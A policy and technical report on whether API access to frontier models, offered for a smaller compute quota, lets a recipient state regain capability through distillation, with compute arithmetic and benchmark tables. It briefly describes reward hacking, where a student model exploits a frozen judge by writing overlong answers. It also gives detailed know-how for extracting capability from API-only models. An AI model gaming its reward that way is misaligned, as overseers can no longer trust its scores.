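# Distillation risk when access to frontier AI models is offered in exchange for smaller compute quotas

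## Offering model access in exchange for a smaller compute quota

An international agreement to restrain artificial intelligence would probably limit computing power, because outsiders can count chips more easily than ideas or talent. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. An agreement that froze roughly those shares, or set unequal quotas for any other reason, would have to give the state with the smaller quota a reason to sign. One option is to offer it access to the other side's best models. The recipient state would build less AI of its own, and its companies, hospitals and ministries would send their requests to models built in the provider state.

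A model's answers can also be used to train other models. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. A developer in the recipient state can do this by collecting the teacher's answers, without holding a copy of the teacher. Anyone assessing such an exchange therefore needs to know how much, if any, of the capability the quota is meant to withhold could be regained through access, and whether the provider state could prevent this without ending the service it promised.

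### Compute, and why an agreement would cap it

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. It is measured by the number of chips or by the number of operations they carry out. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is measured by its total number of FLOP.

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. Most customers have no copy of the weights and use the model through an API, an interface that sends their software's requests to the provider's computers and returns the answers. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight.

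Compute suits a treaty better than the other ingredients of AI do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues this on the grounds that inspectors could see it. Training a leading model takes expensive buildings full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each nuclear-related item that supplier states control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Compute also roughly tracks capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, some 10,000 times as much as its GPT-2. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI, though Anthropic sells model access and the paper argues for a continued American lead.

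Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) advocate a compute cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but they would rather limit what a trained model can do. They settle for limiting compute because, they write, nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. At that rate, a quota fixed in FLOP would permit a better model every year, even without distillation.

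### Two kinds of quota

A compute quota can mean a cap on the chips a state holds or on the floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train any one model. Chip quotas are usually measured in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI.

The chip quota limits how fast a state can compute, and the run quota limits how much compute it may use on a single model. Neither can replace the other. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at half their peak speed could perform 10^24 FLOP in under six hours and about 1.5 × 10^27 in a year, enough for more than 70 runs the size of GPT-4's. A chip quota at that level would barely restrict any individual run. With only a run quota, the state could accumulate hardware and exceed the limit within days of deciding to leave the agreement.

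A chip quota and a run quota also leave the recipient state with different shortages. Chips are used for inference as well as training, so a tight chip quota may leave a state unable to serve its own population even with models it already has. API access fills that gap because the models run on the provider's chips. Under a run quota alone, the state may have plenty of chips and lack only a first-rate model to run on them. Access would be useful in both cases, but the second state is better placed to distil because it has spare hardware for training student models up to the permitted size.

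For concrete numbers, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most useful text. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that AI far beyond human ability would probably cause human extinction, and their purpose is to stop anyone from building it until it can be made safe. The draft uses both kinds of limit:

| What the draft limits | Level | What happens above it |
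|---|---|---|
| A training run | 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| A cluster of connected chips | 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

Post-training is all the training a model gets after its first large run on general data. The separate, lower limit on post-training is aimed at models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had published weights that no treaty could withdraw from circulation. The rationale for the limit is that a treaty could still stop people from substantially reworking these models.

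The chip limit determines how quickly an unmonitored cluster could reach the FLOP limits. At full speed, sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, about ten weeks to reach 10^23, and about two years to reach 10^24. Real clusters run slower. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore break the rules only by running it for a long time or by linking it to others, which the draft also forbids.

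These limits are strict enough that they would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and was, by the paper's assessment, near the state of the art in August 2025. The paper sets the limits below the existing frontier partly to leave a margin for better training methods.

The draft does not, however, offer model access in exchange for a smaller compute quota. Its limits apply equally to "each Party", but the United States and China have more power over governance. They alone make up the first executive council, each with a veto, and inspectors from both must approve any run in the monitored band. The paper mentions inducements for other states, including "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", and economic sanctions if inducements fail. It does not specify whether that infrastructure would include the leading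 models, or on what terms.

Whether all states face the same compute limit matters for distillation. If every state stops at 10^24 FLOP, none has a steadily improving teacher model to offer. Under an unequal agreement, the provider state keeps training larger models while the recipient state stays below its limit, so access becomes more valuable each year, both as a service and as a source of training data.

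### What a provider state could offer

Proposals to offer AI's benefits in exchange for restraint are part of a wider discussion of "benefit sharing". *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides benefit sharing into three forms: sharing the resources that go into AI (compute, data, skilled people, knowledge of training methods), sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money made from them.

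Most of their report concerns poorer countries and development, but one of the motives they discuss resembles a quota deal. States could make benefits conditional on joining an agreement to reduce the risks of AI, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s promoted peaceful nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers. If the promise were credible, they argue, a state that is behind might gain more by cutting its own AI investment and enjoying the shared benefits than by staying in a risky race. They also caution, drawing on formal models of such races, that sharing a technology can narrow the gap between leader and follower, which gives the follower more reason to compete. Distillation is one way shared access could narrow that gap.

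The three forms are not equally suitable in exchange for a smaller compute quota. Sharing compute would give back what the agreement takes away, and sharing training methods would let the recipient state get more out of each FLOP it is still allowed. The recipient can spend money on anything, but money does not replace a capability that a government regards as strategic, and governments have a poor record of paying. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

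Access is easier to offer because the provider's companies have already built the models and want customers, and the recipient state avoids the expense of developing its own. If the access runs through an API, the provider keeps the weights and can limit how far customers modify the model's behaviour, enforce rules of use, and withdraw the service. This control also gives the provider leverage over the recipient, which the recipient may well resent. Open-weight release, the most generous kind of access, leaves the provider without this control because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

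Offering model access would reverse current practice between the United States and China, the pair of states that matters most. Dennis and colleagues report that in January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all left China, Russia, Iran and North Korea off their lists of countries where their models were available.

### Proposals so far

No government is known to have offered access to its leading models in return for a smaller compute quota, but governments have adopted each half of the exchange separately. The United States has restricted other countries' access to chips without compensating them, through export controls since 2022 and a short-lived January 2025 rule that capped chip exports to most of the world. The United States and China have also both promised AI benefits without asking for a quota in return. China's Global AI Governance Initiative includes access to AI products and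 services for poorer countries, and an American-led partnership announced in 2024 pledged $100 million for training and wider access.

The US and Chinese governments have not discussed such a trade, at least in public. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the September summit in Washington produced a channel for handling AI incidents and a plan for an AI dialogue in November, but no major breakthrough. After the two presidents met again in November, the American treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither report mentions trading compute limits or model access.

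Independent writers have come closer to proposing model access in exchange for a smaller compute quota. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds several that combine safety measures with benefit sharing. The closest match is the essay *Sharing the AI Windfall*, which suggests that the United States give allied states monitored access to its most advanced private models. In exchange, those states would act domestically against the spread of weaponised AI. They would not have to reduce their compute, however, and the offer is only for allies.

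"AI 2040: Plan A", a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, does involve a rival and would compensate it differently. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, China would get access to algorithms and time for its firms to catch up. A provider state that wanted to keep its lead would presumably prefer to rent out its models instead.

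In *How to pace the US frontier*, the same group (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American developers would slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil from. If that is right, giving a rival good access to a frontier that keeps advancing should speed up the rival's progress.

A provider state would also need the legal power to deliver what it promised, since private companies own the models. The United States has been acquiring something like that power. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) denied that it approves private companies' releases.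 The rules remain unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether they prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. So it is unclear whether an American company could now give a foreign state the access such a deal would require.

### Two ways of giving access

Belfield describes two ways a state could receive a model that others have trained. He is writing about a joint project between the United States and its allies, and considers one with China neither feasible nor desirable, but both methods would work in much the same way under a quota deal.

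In the first arrangement, users in every participating country reach the model through a central API. The weights are kept and secured in one place, which lowers the risk of theft and misuse. In the second, the project securely sends the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which can adapt the model to local purposes and run its own API for domestic users. Answers arrive faster and the country depends less on a distant data centre, but someone has to monitor the licensed body to make sure it doesn't copy the model or train dangerous abilities into it.

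A recipient state worried about being cut off would have good reason to ask for the second arrangement, but it would need its own chips to run the model, so its quota would have to allow for them. The provider state would have strong reason to insist on the first. If a licensed body's security failed, or its government decided to break the agreement, the provider would lose control of the weights, and the recipient would have no need to distil the model.

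Belfield compares the second arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the low-enriched fuel to power stations abroad under international inspection, so the customer gets electricity without acquiring an enrichment plant. He also notes that inspectors at those power stations have to guard against diversion of plutonium, which forms in the fuel as the reactor runs. That detail carries over to AI better than the rest of the comparison, and it applies to the central API as well. Ordinary, permitted use of a model produces answers that a developer can store and later train on. Shutting off the API would stop new answers, but the recipient would keep those it had already collected.

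## How one model is trained on another's answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Anyone who runs the model can read all these probabilities, but an API customer usually receives only the text. The first distillation methods used the full probabilities, and many later ones were designed to work without them.

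### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to compress large image and speech recognisers into small ones that need less computation to run. They trained the small model on the large model's probabilities for all the answers, including the wrong ones, whereas an ordinary labelled example identifies only the right answer. A good classifier shown a photograph of a BMW will give a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between these probabilities carries information about how the large model generalises.

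Such small numbers have little effect on training, so the method first enlarges them. A model computes a score z for each option and converts the scores into probabilities:

```
q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. During training, teacher and student use the same raised temperature, and afterwards the student goes back to 1. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, has two parts:

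```
L = (1 − λ) · T² · [ −Σ_i q_i log p_i ]  +  λ · [ −log p_correct ]
```

Here q_i and p_i are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, and p_correct is the student's probability for the known correct answer at temperature 1. Hinton and his co-authors got their best results with a low weight λ on the second part. A higher temperature shrinks the corrections from the first part by a factor of roughly T², so the first part is multiplied by T² to compensate.

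Suppose the text so far is "She poured the coffee into a", and only three words could follow:

| Next word | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 | Target if only the text is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 6 | 0.950 | 0.665 | 1 |
| glass | 3 | 0.047 | 0.245 | 0 |
| shoe | 0 | 0.002 | 0.090 | 0 |

For a student that still gives each word a probability of one third, the bracket in the first part of the loss equals 1.10 at T = 3. Matching the teacher exactly would lower it only to 0.83, because that much comes from the teacher's own uncertainty. The other 0.27 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. Each training step changes a word's score in proportion to the gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, so the score for "cup" rises, and the score for "shoe" falls almost three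 times as much as the score for "glass". With the targets in the last column, the scores for "glass" and "shoe" would fall equally, and the student would not learn from this example that a glass is a more reasonable thing to drink from than a shoe.

The effect was large in the original experiments. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. The small network made 74 errors when it was trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

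### When the API returns only text

A commercial API normally gives the student's owner one column of the table above, the last. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the consequence: the target becomes a 1 for the token the teacher wrote and a 0 for everything else, and the distillation loss turns into the ordinary loss for fine-tuning on examples. For a request x and a teacher-written answer with tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, it is

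```
L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))
```

The training loss penalizes the student at each position for assigning a low probability to the teacher's next token. It sums these penalties over the answer only, as *SODA* (2026) specifies, because the student has to learn to write answers and does not need to predict requests.

Kim and Rush introduced this form for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). They had the large model translate the training sentences, kept its highest-scoring translation of each, and trained the small model on the result. This worked better than matching the large model's probabilities word by word for English to German, and about equally well for Thai to English, even though a single translation can hold little of the large model's total probability. For German to English, it held only 1.3% on average.

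Training on text works partly because the text is sampled from the missing probabilities. A customer who asked the teacher to continue the coffee sentence a thousand times would get "cup" about 950 times, "glass" 47 times and "shoe" twice, and training on all thousand answers would push the student towards the T = 1 column. *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, makes the general point that training on sampled answers has the same objective as training on the probabilities. Samples are noisier, however, because two long answers soon diverge, so at most positions the student sees a single sample.

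An advantage of training on text is that it works with any student model. Matching probabilities requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens, according to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), and models from different companies often do not. The drawback of text, according to the same paper, is that a written answer mixes the teacher's decisions with its phrasing and tone, and a small student uses capacity to learn both.

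Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) describes this text-only form as common practice today and as one stage in a longer training process.

### From a list of tasks to a trained student

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public account of that stage. It reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a training set for reasoning in mathematics, code and science. The researchers used mainly open-weight models as teachers, but trained students only on the text those models produced. In most experiments they varied one step in building the training set, produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same seven-billion-weight student (a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5) and compared test scores.

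The first step is to choose questions. The team tried 62 sources, some written by people and some by models. Quality mattered far more than variety. For code, using the best two sources gave scores about five points higher than using sixteen. The team then kept the harder questions, judging difficulty either by a small OpenAI model's ratings or by the length of a model's answers. This raised scores by about four points in mathematics and six in code compared with picking questions at random.

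The developer then collects the teacher's answers. Asking the teacher each question 16 times worked about as well as asking more questions once each, so a developer with too few good questions can collect several answers to each one.

The team tried several ways of filtering the answers, including having another model verify them and keeping only those that agreed with the majority, but none did significantly better than training on all of them. If that holds more widely, a developer who only imitates a teacher model does not need to know which of its answers are right.

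The best model on offer is not always the one a developer would most want to distil. QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, scored 8 points below DeepSeek-R1 on a test of graduate-level science and 23 below it on another science test, yet student models learned more from QwQ. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) reports a related pattern from earlier work: for a student of fixed size and training budget, a better teacher helps up to a point and then starts to hurt.

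The final training set had 1.2 million examples. The student model fine-tuned on it scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. That was 15 points higher than the score of the same-sized model DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

### Four uses of a teacher behind an API

A developer can ask a teacher model for example answers, written-out reasoning, grades, or new tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists all four among the uses the company believes it found in its own traffic.

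A teacher model's answers are the simplest data to collect, but training on them may do little for a student model that is already competent. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 200,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat and fine-tuned several open-weight models on them. The largest, with 14 billion weights, improved its score from 50.0 to 50.6 on chat questions like those in its training set but dropped from 49.1 to 48.2 on a different set. The students had picked up the teacher's local turns of phrase. Thinking Machines similarly warns that a student can acquire a teacher's confident style without its accuracy.

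A model can learn much more from a reasoning trace, the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer, than from the answer alone. The answer to a competition problem may be a single number, while the trace can run to thousands of tokens and shows a method. The training loss is the same as before, with the trace placed ahead of the answer. DeepSeek produced its distilled models this way. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on about 800,000 samples curated with R1, and the resulting models outperformed small models that it had trained directly by reinforcement learning. A provider can also withhold traces more easily than any other output while still delivering a useful answer.

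Grading works differently, because the student no longer copies anything. In reinforcement learning the student makes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, had its model answer each question 16 times and compared each reward with the average of the group:

```
A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation
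```

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, each right attempt gets A = +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the student learns nothing from the question. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek used fixed rules to set the rewards, such as comparing the result with a known answer or running the program against tests. No such rule exists for an essay or a piece of advice, but a stronger model can judge these. DeepSeek had its own DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers, four times for each pair, and trained a separate reward model on 66,000 pairs that showed a clear preference. A teacher behind an API could compare answers in the same way, and its replies could be very short.

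The student may learn to produce answers that the judge scores highly and neglect the task itself, a problem called reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided model-based rewards for reasoning tasks because of this risk, and used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning.

The last use is to have the teacher write tasks for the student to practise on. In the *OpenThoughts* experiments, training on model-generated mathematics questions worked as well as training on the best human-written ones, with scores of 58.8 and 58.5 respectively. Generated or extracted questions were also among the better sources for code and science. Anthropic describes campaigns that aimed to produce tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning. Each task needs a reliable answer, a set of tests or a judge so that the student's attempts can be scored.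 It also needs to be of the right difficulty, since a task the student always fails gives it no training signal.

### Letting the student write and the teacher correct

A student fine-tuned on a teacher's text learns to predict each token after a passage the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Training on more of the teacher's text does not necessarily fix this mismatch. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) explain in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* that an early error can cascade because it puts the student in a position that no teacher answer reached, where further errors are more likely.

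Song and Zheng give the worst case, from older work on imitation in robotics. If the student errs with a small probability ε at each of n steps, the total error can grow with εn². With a 0.1% chance of error per step, a student that recovers at once will take an average of 0.1 wrong steps over 100 steps, and one that never recovers will take about 5. Over 1,000 steps, the averages are 1 and about 370. Reasoning traces and long software tasks run to many thousands of tokens, so the ability to recover matters a great deal there.

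On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answers it trains on. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a model's way of choosing what to do next.) The student answers a request, and the teacher then reads the answer and computes how likely it would have been to write each token in that place. The correction for each token is

```
log q(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)) − log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))
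```

where q is the teacher's probability and p the student's. Training makes a token more likely where the correction is positive and less likely where it is negative. Averaged over the student's answers, this reduces the KL divergence measured from the student's side.

Thinking Machines gives an example of such a correction. The student, a small Qwen model, was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan and treated the question as plain arithmetic. The heaviest penalties fell on the words that began the wrong line of thought. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed naturally from what came before. Reinforcement learning with a single reward per answer could not have located the error in this way.

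In the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, on-policy training improved students 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as earlier distillation methods did, depending on the task. On-policy training also saves compute, but the teacher has to return probabilities for text the student generated. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that proprietary models commonly return only the text they generate themselves.

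### Doing the same with text alone

Since late 2025 researchers have found several substitutes. In one, Chi and colleagues train a second model, called a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and use its score as the student's reward. The discriminator keeps training as the student improves. This method needs only a stored set of teacher answers. It raised a 14-billion-weight student from 50.0 to 52.1 on the chat test, where GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. Because the student started only 1.7 points behind, the result is weak evidence of a complete transfer of ability. The method did much worse on harder material. When another group applied it to competition mathematics with a smaller student, the score on the 2024 AIME rose only from 24% to 28%.

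*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the teacher grades the student's attempts. For each problem, the teacher is given four of its own solutions and eight attempts by the student, and writes 4 to 12 weighted criteria that separate good work from bad. It then marks each attempt on each criterion without being told who wrote it, and the weighted share of criteria passed becomes the reward. With GPT-5.2 as the teacher, accessed through its API, the student's AIME score rose from 24% to 65%. Two simpler methods scored within four points of that, so the criteria may matter less than having a strong model grade the student's own attempts.

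The same team also tested whether the teacher's probabilities would have worked better than text-only grading. They used an open-weight teacher, which provides both text and probabilities, and kept the student and the problems the same. Across four mathematics tests, fine-tuning on the teacher's text closed 4% of the gap between student and teacher, probability-based on-policy distillation closed 42%, and text-only grading closed 74%. Given one right and one wrong attempt, the grading scored the right one higher about 90% of the time, while the teacher's probabilities favoured it only 35% of the time, worse than guessing. Returning only text therefore does not prevent on-policy training, at least in mathematics.

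How much of the gain comes from the teacher is another matter, because a student that practises on checkable problems improves without one. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoOPD*, include that comparison. In their method an independent checker marks the student's attempts. For each wrong one, Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash points to the error and writes a hint that does not give away the answer, and training then pushes down the tokens that the student itself finds less likely once it has read the hint. Average scores on six mathematics tests were:

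| Training | Student with 4 billion weights | Student with 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on teacher answers | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 35.7 | 32.8 |
| Grading by criteria (Hong and colleagues' method) | 38.1 | 45.2 |
| Hints on errors (*EvoOPD*) | 40.4 | 46.9 |

Practice alone accounts for 19 of the 24 points the smaller student gained, and the teacher adds about 5. For the larger student, the teacher adds 14 of the 30 points gained. Plain imitation produces no gain here, though it worked well in *OpenThoughts*. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference, since this training set had about 17,000 problems and the *OpenThoughts* set had 1.2 million examples with long traces.

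Long tasks remain harder to transfer. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) let a student with 4 billion weights ask a stronger model for advice while working on tasks such as programming and building web pages. The student then practised the same tasks alone, with its successful advised attempts as the reference. Its average score without advice rose from 45.3 to 59.8, while the stronger model scored 80.7. Reinforcement learning without an adviser reached 54.2, and five earlier text-only methods, including the discriminator and the list of criteria, all scored lower than that. Every student in these on-policy experiments was small, with at most 14 billion weights, and nobody has published a comparable test on a student near the frontier.

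### What the student's owner must already have

The uses make different demands on the developer and on the API:

| Use of the teacher | What the student's owner needs | What the API must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Writing answers | A base model, a set of requests, chips for fine-tuning | Text |
| Writing reasoning traces | The same, with more chips because the texts are long | Visible traces, or working written out on request |
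| Grading or commenting on attempts | A model that sometimes succeeds, and chips to generate many attempts as well as to train | Text, for as long as training lasts |
| Generating tasks | The same, plus a way to check attempts (known answers, tests or a judge) | Text |
| Correcting token by token | A student that already writes adequate answers and divides text as the teacher does | Probabilities for text the customer supplies |

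Unlike training on stored answers, traces or tasks, grading requires continued access, because the student's attempts change as it learns and each new batch needs new marks. Cutting off the API would interrupt a run that relies on grading. A developer could prepare by training a reward model on stored judgements, as DeepSeek did with its 66,000 pairs, but a student can exploit a frozen judge more easily. When Chi and colleagues froze their discriminator, the student began exploiting it after about 300 steps by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

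The amount of text the teacher sends back can be modest. In the *EvoOPD* mathematics runs with the smallest student, the teacher processed 187 million tokens, but only 9 million of them were text it sent back. The rest were the requests and the teacher's internal reasoning.

None of these methods creates the base model. Agarwal and colleagues assume the student model's answers are already good enough for feedback to be useful, and Thinking Machines starts from models that have had general training and, usually, further training in the subject. A developer under a compute quota must either train a base model within the quota or download open weights.

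## How much training compute distillation saves, and what it leaves out

Fine-tuning a student on a teacher's answers uses up a compute quota like any other training. Developers estimate how much with a rule of thumb. A model performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, to predict one token. During training, working out how each weight should change takes roughly twice as many again. Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes about

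```
FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D
```

The rule slightly undercounts compute because it ignores the work of relating each token to earlier ones in the text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) adds a correction for this, which matters most for small models reading long texts. For a student with tens of billions of weights, the simple rule is accurate enough to compare a run with a treaty limit.

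### What a distillation run costs

Take a student with 32 billion weights and 800,000 teacher answers, about the number DeepSeek used for its distilled models. Suppose that each answer has 8,000 tokens and that the student goes through the whole set three times. It then processes 19.2 billion tokens, which takes

```
6 × (32 × 10^9) × (19.2 × 10^9) ≈ 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP
```

This is less than half of the 10^22 FLOP above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft allows outside monitored facilities, would finish the run in about a week at 40% of peak speed. The estimate also assumes longer answers than the real ones. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the answers averaged 5,355 tokens and the students trained on them two or three times, which comes to between 1.7 and 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

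A bigger student model needs more compute, though less than its size suggests. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 have 671 billion weights but use only 37 billion of them for any one token, and the rule counts only the weights in use. Training such a model on 100 billion tokens, or 12.5 million answers of 8,000 tokens each, takes about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer would have to report that run, but it is far below the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. Reaching that limit would take 450 billion tokens, or about 56 million answers. So the draft would have banned DeepSeek-V3 but would still allow a great deal of distillation, provided the inspectors approved it.

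| Run | Tokens processed | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilling into 32 billion weights, 800,000 answers, three passes | 19 billion | 3.7 × 10^21 | 1 week |
| Distilling into 37 billion active weights | 100 billion | 2.2 × 10^22 | 6 weeks |
| Training a 32-billion-weight base model, 20 tokens per weight | 640 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| Training the same base model up to the draft's limit | 5.2 trillion | 10^24 | 5 years |

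### The base model is a separate cost

The last two rows of the table show the compute needed to train the base model, which distillation does not supply. The usual rule of thumb for getting the best model out of a fixed amount of compute is twenty tokens per weight. Even at that ratio, training the base model takes 33 times as much compute as the distillation run. Developers of small models generally use far more data, many trillions of tokens, because a small model trained on more data takes less compute to run than a large one of equal ability.

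A state can avoid using its own compute to train a base model by downloading an open-weight one. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at about 5 × 10^24. Both are above the draft's limit for new training. A recipient state that started from R1 and trained it on 100 billion tokens of a better model's answers would use about half a percent of the compute that went into R1, and only that additional compute would count against its quota.

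This shortcut depends on how recent the open-weight models are. If an agreement stopped companies outside the provider state from training above the limit, and the provider's companies didn't release their weights, the freely available base models would stop improving once the agreement took effect. Distillation could still add newer skills to these ageing models, but only to the extent that fine-tuning can supply them.

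### Savings against reinforcement learning

A developer without a teacher model would normally improve a base model by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek compared this with distillation, using two copies of Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems, and fine-tuned the other on R1's answers without any reinforcement learning. The distilled copy scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, while the reinforcement learning copy scored 47.0%. The distilled copy also scored higher on graduate-level science questions (62.1% against 55.0%) and programming problems (57.2% against 40.2%).

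DeepSeek's usual setting was 512 attempts per step, so the reinforcement learning run involved about 5 million attempts, each of which the model had to write and then learn from. If the attempts were as long on average as R1's answers, the run took only about three times as many FLOP as three passes over the distillation data. The gap in chip time was probably wider, because chips are less efficient at writing text one token at a time than at training on finished text. The greater benefit of distillation was a better model, which scored 26 points higher on the AIME than the one trained by reinforcement learning while using, on this estimate, a third of the compute.

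The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba trained its smaller models, first on answers from larger Qwen models and then by on-policy distillation using those models' probabilities. In a test with an 8-billion-weight model, on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and reached 74.4% on the 2024 AIME, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6%. If the GPUs were H100s running at 40% of peak, those times would amount to about 2.6 × 10^21 and 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, the first below the draft treaty's monitoring line and the second above it.

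*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports these figures and attributes the saving to token-by-token correction, which gives the student far more information per attempt than a single reward does. Alibaba could read the teachers' probabilities because the teachers were its own models, but a state with ordinary API access could not, so these figures may not apply to it.

Neither comparison includes the compute used to develop the teacher. Making R1, including its fine-tuning data, took 147,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. If the chips ran at 20% to 40% of peak, that was between 1 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP, at or over the draft's limit on post-training. Fine-tuning a model of the same size on R1's 800,000 answers takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. DeepSeek did this kind of fine-tuning as one stage of making R1, then did more reinforcement learning,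 so the fine-tuning alone would not reproduce R1.

Distillation also lets a developer benefit from the methods that worked for another lab without spending compute on that lab's failed experiments. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on compute for research and development since 2024. They caution, however, that how much distillation transfers is "unclear and disputed". Another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a developer's own training data, and training on them does not always improve the developer's model.

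### Scores outside mathematics

DeepSeek's comparison used reasoning tests, where its data were strongest. Mathematics and code made up 92% of the tokens in the 800,000 answers. Alibaba later tested the same distilled model on a wider range of tasks, alongside R1 and two of its own models. One, QwQ-32B, is a reasoning model the same size as the distilled model. The other, Qwen3-14B, is less than half as large, and Alibaba distilled it from bigger Qwen models using their output probabilities.

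| Test | R1 (teacher) | R1's 32-billion-weight student | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 79.5 | 79.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 49.6 | 69.5 | 70.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Mixed general tasks (LiveBench) | 71.6 | 45.6 | 72.0 | 71.3 |
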